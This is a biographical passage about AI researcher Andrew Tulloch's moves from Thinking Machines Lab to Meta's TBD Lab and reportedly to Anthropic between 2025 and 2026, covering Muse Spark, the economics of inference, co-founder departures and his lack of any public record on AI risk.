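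Other outlets confused the two offers. The Nightly's *Aussie tech ‘genius’ Andrew Tulloch reportedly rejects billion-dollar deal* presented the $1.5 billion as a bid for the company, while Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* referred to a failed $1 billion acquisition. The *Journal* gave no price for the company. Either sum would have been less than the $2 billion in cash Thinking Machines raised that summer.

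Tulloch turned Meta down, and none of his colleagues had left for Meta when the *Journal* published its report on 1 August. The report does not give his reasons. As a co-founder he presumably had a stake in the company, which investors had just valued at $12 billion, but the size of that stake is not public, so the amount of money he was giving up by staying is unknown.

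## Return to Meta, departure and public record on AI risk, October 2025 to December 2026

Tulloch's refusal lasted only a few months. On 11 October 2025, ten days after Tinker's launch, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had left Thinking Machines Lab to join Meta. Shah reported for Reuters that a spokesperson for the startup had confirmed the departure to the *Journal*, saying that "Andrew has decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". Companies often cite "personal reasons" when nobody involved wants to discuss a departure, and the phrase is compatible with almost any motive, including pay.

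The terms on which he joined Meta are not public. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* suggests that he accepted the package the *Journal* had described in August, but the article later says he turned it down.

Meta still needed people who could train large models. Shah linked the company's hiring campaign to the underwhelming performance of Llama 4, the language model it had released in April 2025.

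### TBD Lab

Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 to bring together its work on advanced AI. This followed a reported $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. In August Meta split its AI staff into four teams, according to Fortune (2025). One built products, one ran infrastructure and one worked on longer-term projects. The fourth, TBD Lab, was the core group and included many of the newly hired experts. Meta also froze hiring for its AI division that month, so by October it had either lifted the freeze or made an exception for Tulloch.

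Wang led TBD Lab himself. In a leaked memo, he described it as a small team for training and scaling Meta's largest models, with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as the eventual goal, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. Tulloch's personal site described his job there as "working on superintelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta*.

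Tulloch had spent most of his career on infrastructure, but he joined the team that built the models rather than the infrastructure team. The two kinds of work are hard to separate at this scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. On 10,000 GPUs that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second but spend 60 per cent of their time waiting for data or for one another, the run would take about 17 days. If better software cut the waiting to 50 per cent, it would take about 14. A better model design can also save time by reaching the same ability with fewer operations.

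### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first large model from the new division, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said its team had spent nine months rebuilding its AI software from the ground up, including the model design, training method and data selection. That work would have started around July 2025, so Tulloch, who arrived in October, could have worked on it for about six months.

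The model accepts up to 262,000 tokens of text, images and speech, and replies in text. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. Meta reported that it had reworked pretraining and made training more efficient, which is the area in which Tulloch had most experience. However, *Life After Llama* says Meta did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data or the training methods. Outsiders therefore cannot identify most of the technical choices behind the model or who made them.

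OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o named Tulloch as the data systems lead. No comparable public account of his work at Meta exists, and news reports of his departure do not connect him with a particular component or paper. Because he worked in TBD Lab, he probably contributed to Muse Spark, but it is not known how.

In March 2026 Meta created a separate applied engineering group under Maher Saba, who had worked on virtual reality. Saba reported to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, not to Wang. An internal memo described the group's task as building a "data engine" to improve Meta's models. According to Fortune, many observers took the new group as a sign that Zuckerberg did not want to rely solely on Wang's division. There is no evidence of how the change affected Tulloch.

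### Departure in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent for the general public that can send emails, shop online and carry out other tasks with the user's permission. Muse is a product, not a single model like Muse Spark. The day after the launch, Tulloch told colleagues that he was leaving but did not say where he was going, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, a Chinese summary of the *Journal*'s reporting.

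Albergotti (2026) broke the story that afternoon on the news site Semafor, in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, citing one person briefed on the matter. Albergotti wrote that Tulloch had been putting off his departure until Meta successfully launched Muse and a new family of open-source models, but found no clear reason for the decision to leave.

On Thursday, Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky of the *Journal* reported that Tulloch was joining Anthropic, citing people familiar with the situation. Neither company had confirmed the move when TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* appeared, and Tulloch's website still listed him at TBD Lab that day. The unchanged website is weak evidence against the move, since few people update their websites on the day they resign.

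InternetUA added on 11 September that he would work on performance and inference, making training more efficient and improving how models handle users' requests. The article credits another Ukrainian site, itechua.com, and does not say who supplied the job description. The description is plausible because it fits his career, but that would also have made it easy to guess. News searches turn up nothing about him after 12 September, so the evidence for the move to Anthropic is still the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, and the evidence for his role there is weaker.

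### What work on inference involves

Running a language model poses a different problem from running the decision trees Tulloch worked on in 2013, though the time spent reading memory matters in both. For each token of a reply, the chip must read every parameter the model uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, the chip reads 100 gigabytes per token. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second needs 25 milliseconds to do this, which limits a single user to 40 tokens a second.

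One way engineers can improve on this is to serve many users together. If the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for 50 conversations, it produces up to 2,000 tokens a second in total, and each user still gets 40. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading, so extra users add little time until the chip runs short of computing capacity or memory. Memory often runs out first, because the system keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in each conversation.

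Low-precision arithmetic also helps. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the reading time to 12.5 milliseconds and doubles each user's limit to 80 tokens a second, if the rounding doesn't degrade the model's output too much. Tulloch had studied the same trade-off on phones in 2017 and in recommendation models in 2020.

### Two more co-founders move

Tulloch was the first of three Thinking Machines co-founders to leave and then change employers again within a year.

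| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines Lab | Next employer | Employer after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Anthropic, September 2026 (reported) |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |

*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, an early employee. Accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Murati reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote to her staff that Zoph had told Murati he was considering leaving and that Murati fired him two days later. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. At least two more researchers left Thinking Machines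 Lab that week.

Metz joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in the last week of August 2026, reporting to Wang, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). So he and Tulloch were colleagues again for about two weeks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, Zoph became a vice-president of research at Google, and a company spokesperson said he would bring his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini models. Meta had also hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab in the spring, according to TNW.

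### Explanations for the moves

In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman offered several explanations for why new AI companies lose staff. They wrote about these startups as a group, and their one inside source, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines Lab employees, was talking about the January departures, not Tulloch's.

That researcher thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman added that a startup's shares can be worth a lot on paper but are hard to sell. Google and Meta, which are public companies, had given some researchers shares they could sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed going public within a year or two.

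The evidence that pay mattered to Tulloch is mixed. The pay cut at OpenAI worried him in 2016, but in 2025 he turned down Meta's reported offer and then rejoined the company on unknown terms. Meta may have improved its offer, or he may have changed his mind about the startup or about what he wanted to do.

His second move is harder to explain by pay. If Meta's final terms resembled the reported offer and paid out evenly over six years, he would have collected about 15 per cent of the total in eleven months and given up the rest. He would have lost less if Meta paid him faster, and Anthropic may have compensated him for the loss. TNW had reported in August that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry, but its offer to Tulloch is not public.

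Kahn and Goldman suggest access to computing power as a reason for changing companies, but they quote no employee who gives it. A young company has few customers to serve, so it can devote most of its chips to research, but it may struggle to buy enough of them. This could help explain why someone who trains very large models would leave a startup for Meta. It explains less about the move from Meta to Anthropic, since both companies were building their own data centres and renting more capacity.

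Dissatisfaction with the work is also possible. The former OpenAI researcher described frustration inside Thinking Machines Lab about the "lack of clarity on where the product direction was going", but said in January that the company had dealt with it "more recently". The problem may therefore have been unresolved when Tulloch left in October, although nobody has said that he shared the frustration, and the company had just released its first product. His reported decision to wait for the launch before leaving Meta suggests an orderly exit, but someone unhappy with the company could also have chosen to leave that way.

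The former researcher also suggested that Simo had hired the group partly to disrupt Thinking Machines Lab's attempt to raise money, reportedly at a valuation of $50 billion. That motive would not explain why anyone accepted the rival's offer. None of these explanations has direct support in Tulloch's case, because he has not publicly given a reason for either move.

### Public record on AI risk

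Tulloch has made no known public statement on AI alignment, safety, risk or governance. The news reports on his moves in 2025 and 2026 do not quote him on these subjects, and he did not respond to the *Journal*'s request for comment when he left Meta. His research papers and his talk on TVM deal with speed, memory, accuracy and the cost of running models. He could still have mentioned these subjects in an interview or in his Hacker News comments (under the name ajtulloch), or signed an open letter about them.

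Company safety documents do not establish Tulloch's own views on AI risk. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes the company's safety testing, but Tulloch's credits there are not for safety work. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and gives the company's assessment that the remaining risks of using the model in the Meta AI assistant are acceptable. Tulloch's description of his job as "working on superintelligence" shows what he understood the aim of the work to be, but not how dangerous he thought it was.

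Tulloch's reported choice of Anthropic, a company that often warns about the dangers of AI, is no better a guide to his own views on those dangers. People who have worked there can disagree sharply about whether the company should be building such systems at all. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the day before Tulloch announced his departure from Meta, and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon's resignation is unlikely to have influenced Tulloch's decision to leave, because Albergotti's account places that decision before the launch of Muse.
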